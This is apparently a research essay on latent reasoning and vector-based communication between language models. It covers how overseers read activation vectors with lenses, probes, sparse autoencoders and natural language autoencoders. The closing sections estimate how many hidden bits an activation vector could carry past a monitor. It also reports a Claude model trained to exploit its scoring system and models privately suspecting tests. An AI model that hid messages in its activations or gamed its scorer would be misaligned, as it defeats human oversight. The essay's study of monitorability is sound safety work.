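A proof that some weights can search this way doesn't show that training finds them. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, tried to make models do it by restricting what a thought can be. They found that top-layer vectors and token embeddings have very different statistics, which may be one reason that models struggle to use Coconut's raw vectors as inputs. Their method converts the top-layer vector into probabilities over the vocabulary and averages the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, so a thought might be 60% the embedding of "12" and 40%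 the embedding of "15".

The resulting models beat ones trained on written reasoning on six mathematics benchmarks, with reasoning chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. Deng, Pang and their colleagues report that the thoughts combined several lines of reasoning instead of compressing one. Restricting each thought to a weighted average of embeddings leaves less room in it, since such an average can't be just any vector. The researchers also found that the embeddings vary mainly along a limited number of directions. Accuracy improved anyway, which is another sign that earlier models weren't short of room.

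Other evidence for parallel search is weaker. Du and colleagues found that the token probabilities implied by each thought were spread more evenly over the top candidates in their trained model than in an untrained one. They interpret this as the model keeping several hypotheses open. Uncertainty about the next token would also spread the probabilities, so evidence of parallel search would have to show that the model later develops more than one of the candidates.

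### What the formal comparison proves

Xu and Sato ask which problems each kind of reasoning can solve in a given number of steps. They represent a calculation as a network of operations, some of which depend on the results of others. Its size is the total number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. Combining 1,024 values in pairs until one is left takes 1,023 operations but has a depth of 10.

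In this construction, a written chain of thought carries out one operation per step, so the number of steps grows with the size of the computation. Coconut and looped models carry out all the operations at one level together, because one vector can hold the results of many operations while a token holds only one. Their number of steps therefore grows with the depth of the computation.

These constructions show how many steps are enough. To prove that written reasoning needs more steps than latent reasoning, Xu and Sato use circuit classes. TC^k is the set of problems that circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)^k can solve, where n is the input length and the gates can count how many of their inputs are on. With (log n)^k steps, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while written reasoning can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). Under standard assumptions in complexity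 theory, this means latent reasoning can solve problems that written reasoning can't in the same number of steps.

The theorem lets the model's width grow with the problem. In the basic construction, the vector's width has to be about the size of the whole circuit. Each entry needs only a constant number of bits for one version of the result and on the order of log n bits for the other. So the advantage comes from having many entries, and a model with a fixed width of 4,096 has that advantage only for problems whose intermediate results fit in the vector.

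Written reasoning has its own advantage because a model can draw its tokens at random. This lets the model estimate the number of solutions to a problem by sampling, even when exact counting is intractable. Xu and Sato prove that deterministic latent reasoning can't match this for some problems, again under complexity assumptions. It also can't reproduce some probability distributions that a written chain can sample from.

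### Replacing the thoughts

If a thought carries information the model needs, replacing the thought should make the model's answers worse. Chen and colleagues cite several causal studies in which latent tokens turned out to be shortcuts or placeholders. Kshirsagar's 2026 chess study is a detailed example, with the same tests run before and after reinforcement learning.

Kshirsagar fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 12,002 chess positions, each paired with a good move and a written explanation in five sections. Staged training then replaced the first two sections with two continuous thoughts each. After this, the model chose a legal move in 48 of 100 test positions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded first legal moves and then good ones raised this to 61. In a separate pair of runs, Kshirsagar tampered with the four thoughts in different ways and counted legal moves again.

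| What fills the four thought positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over 30 other boards | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of matching length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Vectors of zeros | 1% | 9% |

(The score for the undisturbed model after training is 58% here and 61% in the main test because of small numerical differences between runs.)

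The model did just as well with the fixed vector and the random ones, which contain nothing about the board being played. Four thoughts of 5,120 entries each have a format ceiling of about 328,000 bits, and the model apparently used none of that capacity to find legal moves. A repeat with 1,000 board positions after reinforcement learning gave the same result, although the model did slightly worse when the thought positions were removed altogether. It broke down when the thoughts were replaced with zeros, because it had never encountered such an input.

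Kshirsagar concludes that training with thoughts improved the model's weights, but that the thoughts themselves had little effect on the moves it chose. Improved weights could also explain part of the gains in Chen and colleagues' staged models. Chen and colleagues measured what information a probe could extract from the thoughts, but showing that the models used this information would require a substitution test.

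Chess may have been an unusually poor setting for thoughts to make a difference. The model still wrote out the other three sections of its explanation before moving, so it could reason in ordinary text. It also matched the chess engine's preferred move only 9% to 10% of the time, about the same as picking legal moves at random. A model that isn't reasoning well about the position has little to put into a thought. When Kshirsagar replaced a third section with thoughts, the share of legal moves fell to 19%, which suggests that the thoughts couldn't substitute for the written section.

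### Grafting one model's vector into another

Two models can also exchange vectors instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, compares three things a sender can transmit. Token embeddings are the simplest but don't include anything the sender has computed. Hidden states include intermediate results. The key-value cache is the most informative, because the receiver can attend to all of the sender's earlier positions.

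Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, send a single hidden state from one model to another. Model A processes its prompt up to a middle layer, and model B does the same with a different prompt. The software then combines the two models' last-token vectors, and B continues from the result. Replacing B's vector with A's worked better than adding or averaging the two. Ramesh and Li suggest that a sum or average falls outside the range of vectors B normally processes, and that replacement loses little because B's other positions still hold most of the information in its prompt.

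In one test, A read a sentence saying a person was at a certain landmark, and B had to name the country the person was in. With replacement, B did almost as well as a single model that had read both prompts, and better than when A sent a written message. Across a wider set of tasks, the method improved on written communication by up to 27% and used less than a quarter of the computation.

The vector gave B the information it needed, but picking one of roughly 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, which would fit in one token. Sending the vector helps in this test because it already contains facts about the landmark that A's next token might leave out, so A doesn't have to choose what to write. Ramesh and Li propose a linear map, trained once on ordinary text, to convert one model's vectors for use in another model with different internal representations.

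### Sending a whole sequence of hidden states

In Du and colleagues' system, Interlat, the sender writes a plan for a task, and the system collects the sender's top-layer vector at every token. A small trained network called an adapter adjusts these vectors before they go to the receiver as inputs. The receiver must also be trained. Without the adapter, the receiver's success rate on household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld fell from 70% to 4%.

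The table gives success rates for two receivers, on kinds of rooms that appeared in training ("seen") and on new ones ("unseen").

| What the receiver gets | Qwen2.5-7B, seen | Qwen2.5-7B, unseen | Llama-3.1-8B, seen | Llama-3.1-8B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the sender's plan | 70.5% | 65.4% | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| Written plan, with a receiver fine-tuned on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% | 69.4% | 70.8% |
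| Nothing | 62.1% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| Vectors from a different task's plan | 61.4% | 61.9% | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% | 60.7% | 64.9% |

The receiver did much worse with vectors from the wrong task than with the right ones, which is good evidence that it uses their content. However, training directly encouraged this by rewarding the receiver for responding differently to matching and mismatched vectors. For Qwen in unseen rooms, random vectors also did nearly as well as the real ones, so most of the small gain there can't have come from the plan.

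A receiver given the vectors scored 1 to 3 percentage points higher than one trained on written plans in seen rooms, and at most half a point higher in unseen ones. On a mathematics benchmark, written reasoning scored higher overall, 38.4% to 36.9%, though Interlat did slightly better on the hardest problems. The vectors therefore delivered about as much useful information as text, although their nominal capacity was thousands of times greater.

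Du and colleagues also trained a sender to compress its message by producing continuous thoughts instead of writing a plan first. Eight vectors, under 2% of the full message, gave Qwen a success rate of 66.4% in seen rooms, about halfway between its rates with no message and with the full one. In unseen rooms the rate was 60.5%, no better than with no message. Generating the eight vectors took 0.2 seconds, compared with 9.2 seconds for the full message.

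In hidden communication, the receiver doesn't have to be related to the sender, because a model can be trained to read hidden states from another company's model. A Llama receiver trained on vectors from a Qwen model reached 71.0% and 71.4%, slightly better than with vectors from its own family.

### LatentMAS and its theorem

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that requires no training. Several copies of one model play different roles, such as planner, critic and solver. Each copy produces up to 80 continuous thoughts, using a matrix computed from the model's embeddings to convert each top-layer vector into something closer to a normal input. It then passes its entire key-value cache to the next copy, and only the last copy writes an answer.

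Zou and colleagues prove that the handover is lossless, meaning that the receiver gets exactly the keys and values it would have computed if it had processed the sender's inputs and thoughts itself. This holds because both agents are the same model. The proof doesn't show that the cache contains anything the receiver needs.

A second theorem compares thoughts with text. It assumes that every hidden state is a sum of d independent directions, each with a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, and that every combination is possible. There are then 3^d different states, and 3^(dm) different sequences of m thoughts. Text of m′ tokens can match them only if |V|^m′ is at least as large, which means

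m′ ≥ d·m·log 3 / log|V|

For Qwen3-8B, which has a width of 4,096, each thought would carry as much information as about 377 tokens. Zou and colleagues describe thoughts as up to 377 times more efficient than text.

The theorem's result depends almost entirely on its assumption. Three possible values per direction give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per entry, so the theorem is the bandwidth formula with B set to 1.58. The best cramming search achieved about the same number. The assumption also conflicts with the sparse features that autoencoders find in real hidden states, so the result is another upper limit on what thoughts could carry.

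In Zou and colleagues' tests, LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the same team of agents communicating in text, and on average 2.8% to 4.6% more accurate. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 56.7% as a LatentMAS team, 53.3% as a text team and 50.0% alone. The LatentMAS team still wrote about 9,000 tokens per problem, compared with 13,000 for the single model, so its last agent may have done much of the reasoning in text.

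Two later analyses cast doubt on whether the agents exchange much information. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* removed the transfer between agents, and the system did as well or better on mathematics and science. On coding, latent communication improved results over a single agent, but communicating in text improved them substantially more. Replacing the conversion matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, made no significant difference, although Zou and colleagues had measured gains of 2.3% to 5.3% from the conversion.

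*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, presented at ICML 2026, examined the hidden states of a four-agent system. A linear readout could identify almost perfectly the task the agents were working on and the agent a state came from, though identifying one of four agents takes only 2 bits. The states also contained information about whether the answer would be correct, but the states of a single agent working alone contained just as much. The agents' states were highly redundant with one another, and most of the representation space was effectively unused. The paper attributes the channel's apparent richness to the underlying model, not to anything the agents had learned to communicate to each other.

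A vector with unused directions can still carry many bits, since many weak entries can together hold a lot of information. The redundancy is stronger evidence that little new information gets through, because a receiver gains nothing from a second copy of what it already has. Neither result limits what agents could send if training rewarded them for using the spare capacity, which is the possibility that matters for covert channels.

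### What is known about deployed models

The experiments in this section used open models because replacing or sending a hidden state requires access to it. Du and colleagues note that users of a closed model lack that access. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what companies disclose about how their frontier models reason.

OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth. If so, it is a looped model and does some of its reasoning in vectors before producing each token. The report doesn't establish that Astra also feeds top-layer vectors into later positions, as Coconut does, or exchanges vectors with other models. The lack of a public description doesn't show whether a closed model uses any of these methods.

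Training a frontier model in Coconut's style faces at least one practical obstacle. Companies use reinforcement learning heavily to improve reasoning, and it usually works by making successful tokens more probable, but a continuous thought has no token whose probability could be raised. Kshirsagar cites one study in which the standard method failed to improve a Coconut-style model for this reason, and another in which it brought no significant gain to Ouro, a looped model. The chess model did improve, but only in making legal moves. Kshirsagar also tried sampling a token at each thought position so that reinforcement learning could adjust the thoughts too. With that change, legal moves rose from 44% to 50%, less than the 61% reached without it.

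## How much of a vector outside observers can read

A model that reasons or communicates in vectors leaves no transcript of that work, so an overseer has to inspect the vectors. The hidden states at every position are enough to recover the prompt, but an overseer usually has the prompt already and wants to know what the model computed from it. Researchers have four main kinds of tool for this. Lenses translate a vector into words from the model's vocabulary, probes test for one chosen property, sparse autoencoders split the vector into learned features, and some language models can describe a vector in sentences.

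### Lenses

A model's last step turns the top-layer vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens. In the illustration in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "cat" shows up partway through the layers, before the model outputs it. The method needs no training, but it assumes that the middle layers represent words in the same directions as the top layer, which is roughly true near the top and much less so lower down. The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Because of that training, it tends to show the final answer instead of intermediate results.

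*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the vector would alter the top-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The reading of a vector h is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

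where W is the model's output matrix, norm is its usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J leaves vectors unchanged, this is the logit lens.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 in its head. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither number was in the text the model was writing.

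The lens shows only a small part of the vector. Only about 25 words are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the vectors. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, naming 25 of them takes about 340 bits, not counting their strengths. The model also uses some of what the lens misses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage set in the past, it chose the next word correctly even though "past" did not appear in the lens. "Past" appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place.

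The readable part nevertheless strongly influences what the model can report. The researchers split the vector for each concept, such as a particular sport, into a part the lens could read, typically 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the readable part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

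These results come from Claude models, and the method may not work on others. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, describes the Jacobian lens as likely to be "useful (but limited)" for investigating odd behaviour.

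### Probes

A researcher might fit a linear probe to vectors from honest and deceptive answers. Applying the probe to a vector of 4,096 entries takes 4,096 multiplications, so a company could run it on every token a model processes, which makes probes attractive as monitors.

A probe with a yes-or-no output supplies at most 1 bit, and only about the property it was trained to detect. A deception probe reveals nothing about a plan to copy files unless the two are correlated in the training examples. Probes also need labels, which are hard to get for the properties overseers care about most, because nobody can look up what a model really intends. A linear probe can also miss information that a nonlinear decoder would recover, as the two-features example showed.

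A probe can detect things that more elaborate tools miss. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports concepts that a linear probe could decode from a model's vectors but that a language model trained to describe those vectors did not mention.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from unlabelled vectors, so nobody has to choose a property in advance. People or other models then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and an observer reading the features would not see that part.

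The share of a signal's variance that a tool explains is a poor guide to how much of its information the tool recovers. In the earlier example of a noisy vector, four entries held 99% of the signal power but carried only about 33 of the 2,080 bits. A tool that read only those four would explain 99% of the signal's variance but recover less than 2% of its information.

A more direct check is to replace the original vector in the model with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Losing even a little variance can make them much worse, as it did when Tarasov and colleagues simplified their crammed vectors.

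Good scores also don't guarantee that the dictionary contains the model's own features. In an experiment cited by Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Models that describe vectors in words

An activation oracle is a language model, usually a fine-tuned copy of the one under study, that takes in a vector and answers questions about it. Its answers can be guesses based on the question instead of the vector, and asking the original model may work just as well. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports an informal test in which Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were errors. Asking Qwen follow-up questions gave similar results.

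*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes a vector without being given a question about it. The system has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a vector in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the vector from that description alone. Both parts first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each vector. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer, with a higher reward the closer the estimate is to the original vector.

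For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors explained 60–80% of the variance, so 20–40% was lost in the translation into English. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made little difference, which is evidence against a private code between the two parts.

The descriptions can reveal things a model doesn't write. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description indicating that the model thought it was being tested. In 7 of those 10, the model never expressed the suspicion in its output. In ordinary coding sessions, two conversations (4%) had such a description, and both were about designing evaluations.

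Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring system. That idea did appear in descriptions written in words, and agents given these descriptions could find the cause of the habits without seeing the training data. The result depended on the layer, since descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual habits but not the scoring system.

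### How accurate the descriptions are

Researchers can't look up the true meaning of a vector, so they mostly check claims about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of such claims hold up for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. In a typical error, the description names a specific Korean chronicle when the text is about Korean historical records but doesn't mention that chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

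In the same follow-up study, the researchers trained their own system on Qwen2.5-7B and found that a good reconstruction doesn't require a true description. After the normal procedure, the system's reconstructions explained 70% of the variance, but only 7.6% of the claims in its descriptions were accurate, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. They then repeated the training with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. This version's reconstructions explained 68% of the variance, and 99.3% of its claims were wrong. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the part of a description about the last token matters most for reconstruction. The falsehoods may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to use.

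Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to judge descriptions of vectors. A vector's true description beat descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. It beat a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. These descriptions were good enough to distinguish one vector from another, but they gave little help in deciding whether a particular statement about a vector was true.

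Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related objection to the evidence about evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that descriptions mention testing less often when the prompts are more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the vector encoded only that a prompt looked artificial, so the result doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

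Interventions provide stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of the "rabbit" rhyme, changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to Opus 4.6's state at the line break. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, so at least some of the description's content was connected to what the model did next.

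A description may also contain facts stored in the describing model but not in the model under study, as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) checks for this kind of guessing by giving the oracle vectors from identical tokens in different contexts and testing whether its answers differ. They should differ if the oracle is using the vectors and not just the words.

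Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's vectors provide information beyond the text itself. They had Qwen3-8B infer a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own vectors than when it read the passages. They also reduced false claims in the descriptions by rewarding accurate ones during a short final stage of training. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

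### What fits in a hundred tokens

A 100-token description can give an observer at most about 1,700 bits, at 16.97 bits per token. It carries about 300 bits if we assume 3 bits per token for ordinary text, as we did earlier.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens of ordinary English | about 300 |
| 100 tokens, upper limit | about 1,700 |
| Text supplied by one crammed vector, Llama-3.1-8B | 4,866 |
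| Which 300 of 12 million features are active | up to about 5,000 |
| Format ceiling, 4,096 entries of 16 bits | 65,536 |

Even a perfectly efficient code of 1,700 bits could identify only about 90 active features out of 12 million, and one of 300 bits could identify about 15. So a description of this length can't report everything a vector could hold, however well its author is trained.

Descriptions that explain 70% of a vector's variance may still miss most of its information, which could lie in the remaining 30%. Vectors in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries. If these followed independent bell curves of equal width, explaining 70% of the variance would take at least ½·log₂(1/0.3), or 0.87 bits, per entry, about 3,100 bits in total. The Qwen descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, or about 2,600 bits at most. They could reach 70% only because the real vectors vary mainly in a small number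 of directions or follow predictable patterns.

An overseer doesn't need to read everything in the vector. Saying whether a model is lying takes 1 bit, and a description that left out the grammar and formatting but included the lie would be a good one. The limit also applies to each description separately, so an overseer can ask for several or put further questions to an oracle. Asking works best when the overseer knows the possible answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) had four oracles look for a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. All four were most accurate when they scored each word on a list of candidates instead of answering freely.

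I think the reply is right about the amount of information but says nothing about how the tool selects it.

The verbalizer is rewarded for reconstructing the vector, but a fact that matters for safety can contribute almost nothing to the vector's variance. Bazzani and Mossing saw signs of this conflict. With long training, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. If the vector holds an arbitrary message, such as a password, an observer needs the exact string, which is the kind of detail these descriptions most often get wrong.

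The computation required also limits how much text observers can cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system writes about 500 tokens for every vector it describes, so they consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one evaluation, they sampled 50 tokens per transcript and detected suspicion of a test less often than the model openly expressed it. Averaging vectors over a stretch of text takes less computation, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it dilutes information present at only a few positions. Recovery of a secret word fell steadily as the stretch got longer.

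### Reading continuous thoughts

Most of these tools were developed for models that reason in text. Researchers have also tried the logit lens, patching and probes on a small latent-reasoning model, a version of Llama-3.2-1B that produces six continuous thoughts before answering. They trained it with CODI, which teaches one model to solve problems both in writing and in continuous thoughts, and pushes its internal state just before the answer to match in both cases.

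The task was three-step arithmetic. For example, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, each member then recruits 2 more, and the model has to give the final size. The logit lens showed the first intermediate result, 8, in the third thought and the second, 16, in the fifth. Most of the other thoughts were hard to interpret.

Patching showed that the model used these numbers. Replacing the third or fifth thought with an average from other problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, while using an average from problems with different results lowered it. Replacing the fifth thought this way also made the model give the answer matching the new number much more often than replacing it with a random vector did. When the researchers removed the specific numbers from the model's representation of the question, it almost never answered correctly. Restoring the thoughts brought accuracy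 back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. The recovered content is two small whole numbers of a few bits each.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ran a broader test on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, each trained with both Coconut and CODI. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any thoughts. When a single model learned to answer both with and without them, Coconut's thoughts did not improve its results on these puzzles. This suggests that the high ProntoQA score in Chen and colleagues' experiments may come more from the training than from the thoughts.

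The models did need their thoughts for grade-school arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten most likely tokens for each thought for a complete correct solution. They found one in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, and in 24% to 36% of those answered incorrectly. When they searched for solutions to other problems, they found them in only 2% to 8% of cases. The search could also use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate of finding correct solutions dropped to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, because their thoughts mostly contained results and not the numbers that produced them.

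Finding a solution this way doesn't show that continuous thoughts produced it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared latent-reasoning versions of GPT-2 small with a control that had fixed, learned inputs at the thought positions, so no thought fed into the next. Intermediate results were readable with the logit lens even more often in the control than in the CODI model. Removing the thoughts was more informative. It cut Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7% but left it at about 98% on a graph puzzle.

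Tests on larger models are less detailed. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 8 billion weights, shifting latent thoughts along directions found by probes improved reasoning without retraining. These models are small by current standards, and the arithmetic tasks have known intermediate steps that a researcher can look for.

### Thoughts trained without written solutions

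Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. This training encourages a model to keep the vectors it reasons with close to its representations of words and numbers, which are what the logit lens detects. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be due to this training.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers would provide no such anchor. Any code that the later layers could use would get the same reward, including one that stored the number 16 in a direction unrelated to the token "16". The logit lens would then show nonsense. A probe could still find the number if researchers knew to look for it and had labelled examples, but they might not know which intermediate results the model used.

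None of these experiments settles whether this happens. Kshirsagar's chess model went through reinforcement learning, but only after staged training on written explanations. The experiments also tested whether the model used its thoughts, not whether an observer could read them. Researchers could test this directly by training two otherwise identical models, one from written solutions and one from rewards alone, on a task where both need their thoughts, and then comparing how many of the necessary intermediate results each tool recovers from each model.

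## When spare capacity becomes a hidden communication channel

An overseer might be unable to read thoughts that a model learned from rewards alone, but would still know that the model was passing vectors from one step to the next. With hidden communication, the overseer doesn't know there is a message at all. Computer security researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their work helps show when spare room in a vector would be dangerous.

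### Covert channels and steganography

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a hired program from leaking its customer's data to the program's owner. Some leaks go through storage, such as a file that the owner reads later. Others go through legitimate output, such as the bill for the service, which could encode a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson reserved the term covert channel for paths "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program could alternate between heavy and light use of a machine while another program measured the slowdown. The signal would be noisy, but a suitable code could get a message through however small the effect. Security researchers now use the term for any path that, without the overseer noticing, carries information it was not meant to carry.

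Steganography is hiding a message inside other content so that nobody suspects it is there. Gustavus Simmons gave the problem its modern form in 1983 with a story about two prisoners planning an escape, whose warden passes on their letters only if he can read them. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) works through an example from verifying a nuclear test ban. Monitoring equipment sends enciphered messages with extra digits that prove they are genuine. The host country has a key to decipher them and check that they contain nothing else. But suppose every message has two enciphered versions that decipher to the same text. The host finds the expected text either way, but a receiver who can tell the versions apart learns one extra bit.

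In that scheme, each hidden bit uses up one of the bits that prove the message genuine. Simmons then found a way to hide bits without using up any of these. In two digital signature schemes of the time, a signed message was three times as long as its text, and a third of the signed message's bits served no purpose. He showed how to fill them with a hidden message that would be as hard to detect as the signature scheme was to break.

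Activation vectors have similar spare capacity. The cramming experiments showed that many different vectors can make a model reproduce the same text, so the choice of vector could carry another message that an overseer wouldn't notice by decoding the text.

### Unreadable messages and hidden ones

Continuous thoughts and the vectors that systems such as Interlat pass between models openly serve as messages. An overseer knows where they are and how much information they can carry, and can often tell when a tool fails to read them. An operator could then refuse to run the system until the tools improved.

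When a message is hidden under ordinary content, a tool might correctly report that the vector is about fishing but miss a faint pattern that encodes the number 7. Nothing in the report would suggest that it was incomplete.

Unreadable vectors can also provide cover for hidden messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) observes that encrypted data arouses suspicion, which is why some senders need to conceal that they are sending anything. An unreadable vector would likewise stand out among readable ones, but not in a system where all the vectors were unreadable.

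### How much fits under ordinary content

Suppose a vector of 4,096 entries holds ordinary content and the sender adds a weak second signal. For a receiver that can't predict the ordinary content, that content acts as noise. If r is the hidden signal's power divided by the power of the ordinary content, the Gaussian formula gives a capacity of

C = (4,096/2) · log₂(1 + r)

A signal with 1% of the power of the ordinary content can carry at most about 29 bits per vector, and a signal with 0.1% can carry at most about 3 bits. Power is the square of size, so the 1% signal is a tenth as large as the ordinary content in a typical entry of the vector.

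The calculation assumes that the ordinary content follows a bell curve, is equally strong in every direction, and is unknown to both sender and receiver. It also assumes ideal coding over many vectors. Some of the ways real activations depart from these assumptions lower the capacity, but several others could make it much larger.

A receiver may be able to estimate the ordinary content and subtract it, for example if it is a copy of the sending model that has processed the same text. If this removes 99% of the content's power, the hidden signal is as strong as what remains, and the limit rises from 29 bits to 2,048.

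The sender also has an advantage because it computes the ordinary content that interferes with the hidden message. "Writing on Dirty Paper", a classic paper in information theory, shows that interference the sender knows in advance need not reduce a Gaussian channel's capacity. To exploit this, a model would have to learn to compute a code that adapts to the content, all in a single pass.

Ordinary content also varies mostly along relatively few directions. Suppose 1,000 directions hold 99% of its power and the other 3,096 share the last 1%. A hidden signal with 1% of the total power, spread over those 3,096 directions, is as strong there as the ordinary content. It can carry half a bit per direction, or about 1,550 bits in total.

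Other departures from the ideal case reduce the capacity. Short messages can't reliably reach the Gaussian limit, later layers aren't ideal decoders, and a sender that writes in one pass will make errors. The 29-bit figure therefore illustrates one case and is not a safe upper limit for a real model.

### The square-root law

If a sender added the 1% signal to every vector, an overseer who knew the usual strength of the ordinary content could detect the signal by averaging over enough vectors. In the Gaussian example, the average squared size of a vector's entries varies by about 2.2% from one vector to the next, so a 1% rise in a single vector could easily be chance. The average over 100 vectors varies by only about 0.22%, so a 1% rise in that average would be about 4.5 standard deviations.

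Bash and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Let α be the probability that the warden raises a false alarm when there is no message, and β the probability that the warden misses a real one. A warden who guesses has α + β = 1, and the sender wants to keep the sum close to that. Over n uses of a Gaussian channel, the sender can do this while reliably delivering a number of bits proportional to √n. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the warden becomes almost certain to detect the message or the receiver can't decode it reliably.

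The square root arises because the warden can average over all n uses. The warden's uncertainty about the average power shrinks as 1/√n, so the sender has to reduce the hidden signal's power at the same rate. At low power, the number of hidden bits per use is proportional to the power, so it also falls towards zero as 1/√n. The total over n uses therefore grows as n × 1/√n, which is √n.

The theorem assumes that the receiver and the warden both face noise, and that the sender knows a lower bound on the warden's noise. It also assumes that the sender and receiver share a codebook the warden doesn't have. A warden who could observe the sender's channel without noise would detect any transmission.

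Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, study a case closer to a hidden message in an activation vector. The sender adds a weak signal to public content, and the warden subtracts as much of that content as possible before looking for the signal. The most that the sender can hide is approximately

(σ₀²/σ_B²) · √(δn) / ln 2 bits

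Here σ₀² is the noise left after the warden's subtraction, σ_B² is the receiver's noise, and δ is the most that the probability distributions with and without a message may differ, as measured by relative entropy. This limit keeps α + β at or above 1 − √(δ/2).

The table gives this formula's results for vectors of 4,096 entries, assuming equal noise for the warden and the receiver. Setting δ = 0.02 keeps α + β at 0.9 or more.

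| Vectors sent | Hidden bits in total | Hidden bits per vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 131 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,306 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,058 | 0.013 |

The formula is for long messages, so the first row is only a rough guide. If the warden's leftover noise were ten times the receiver's, every total would be ten times as large. An overseer can therefore reduce these totals by predicting ordinary activations more accurately, even without knowing what message to look for.

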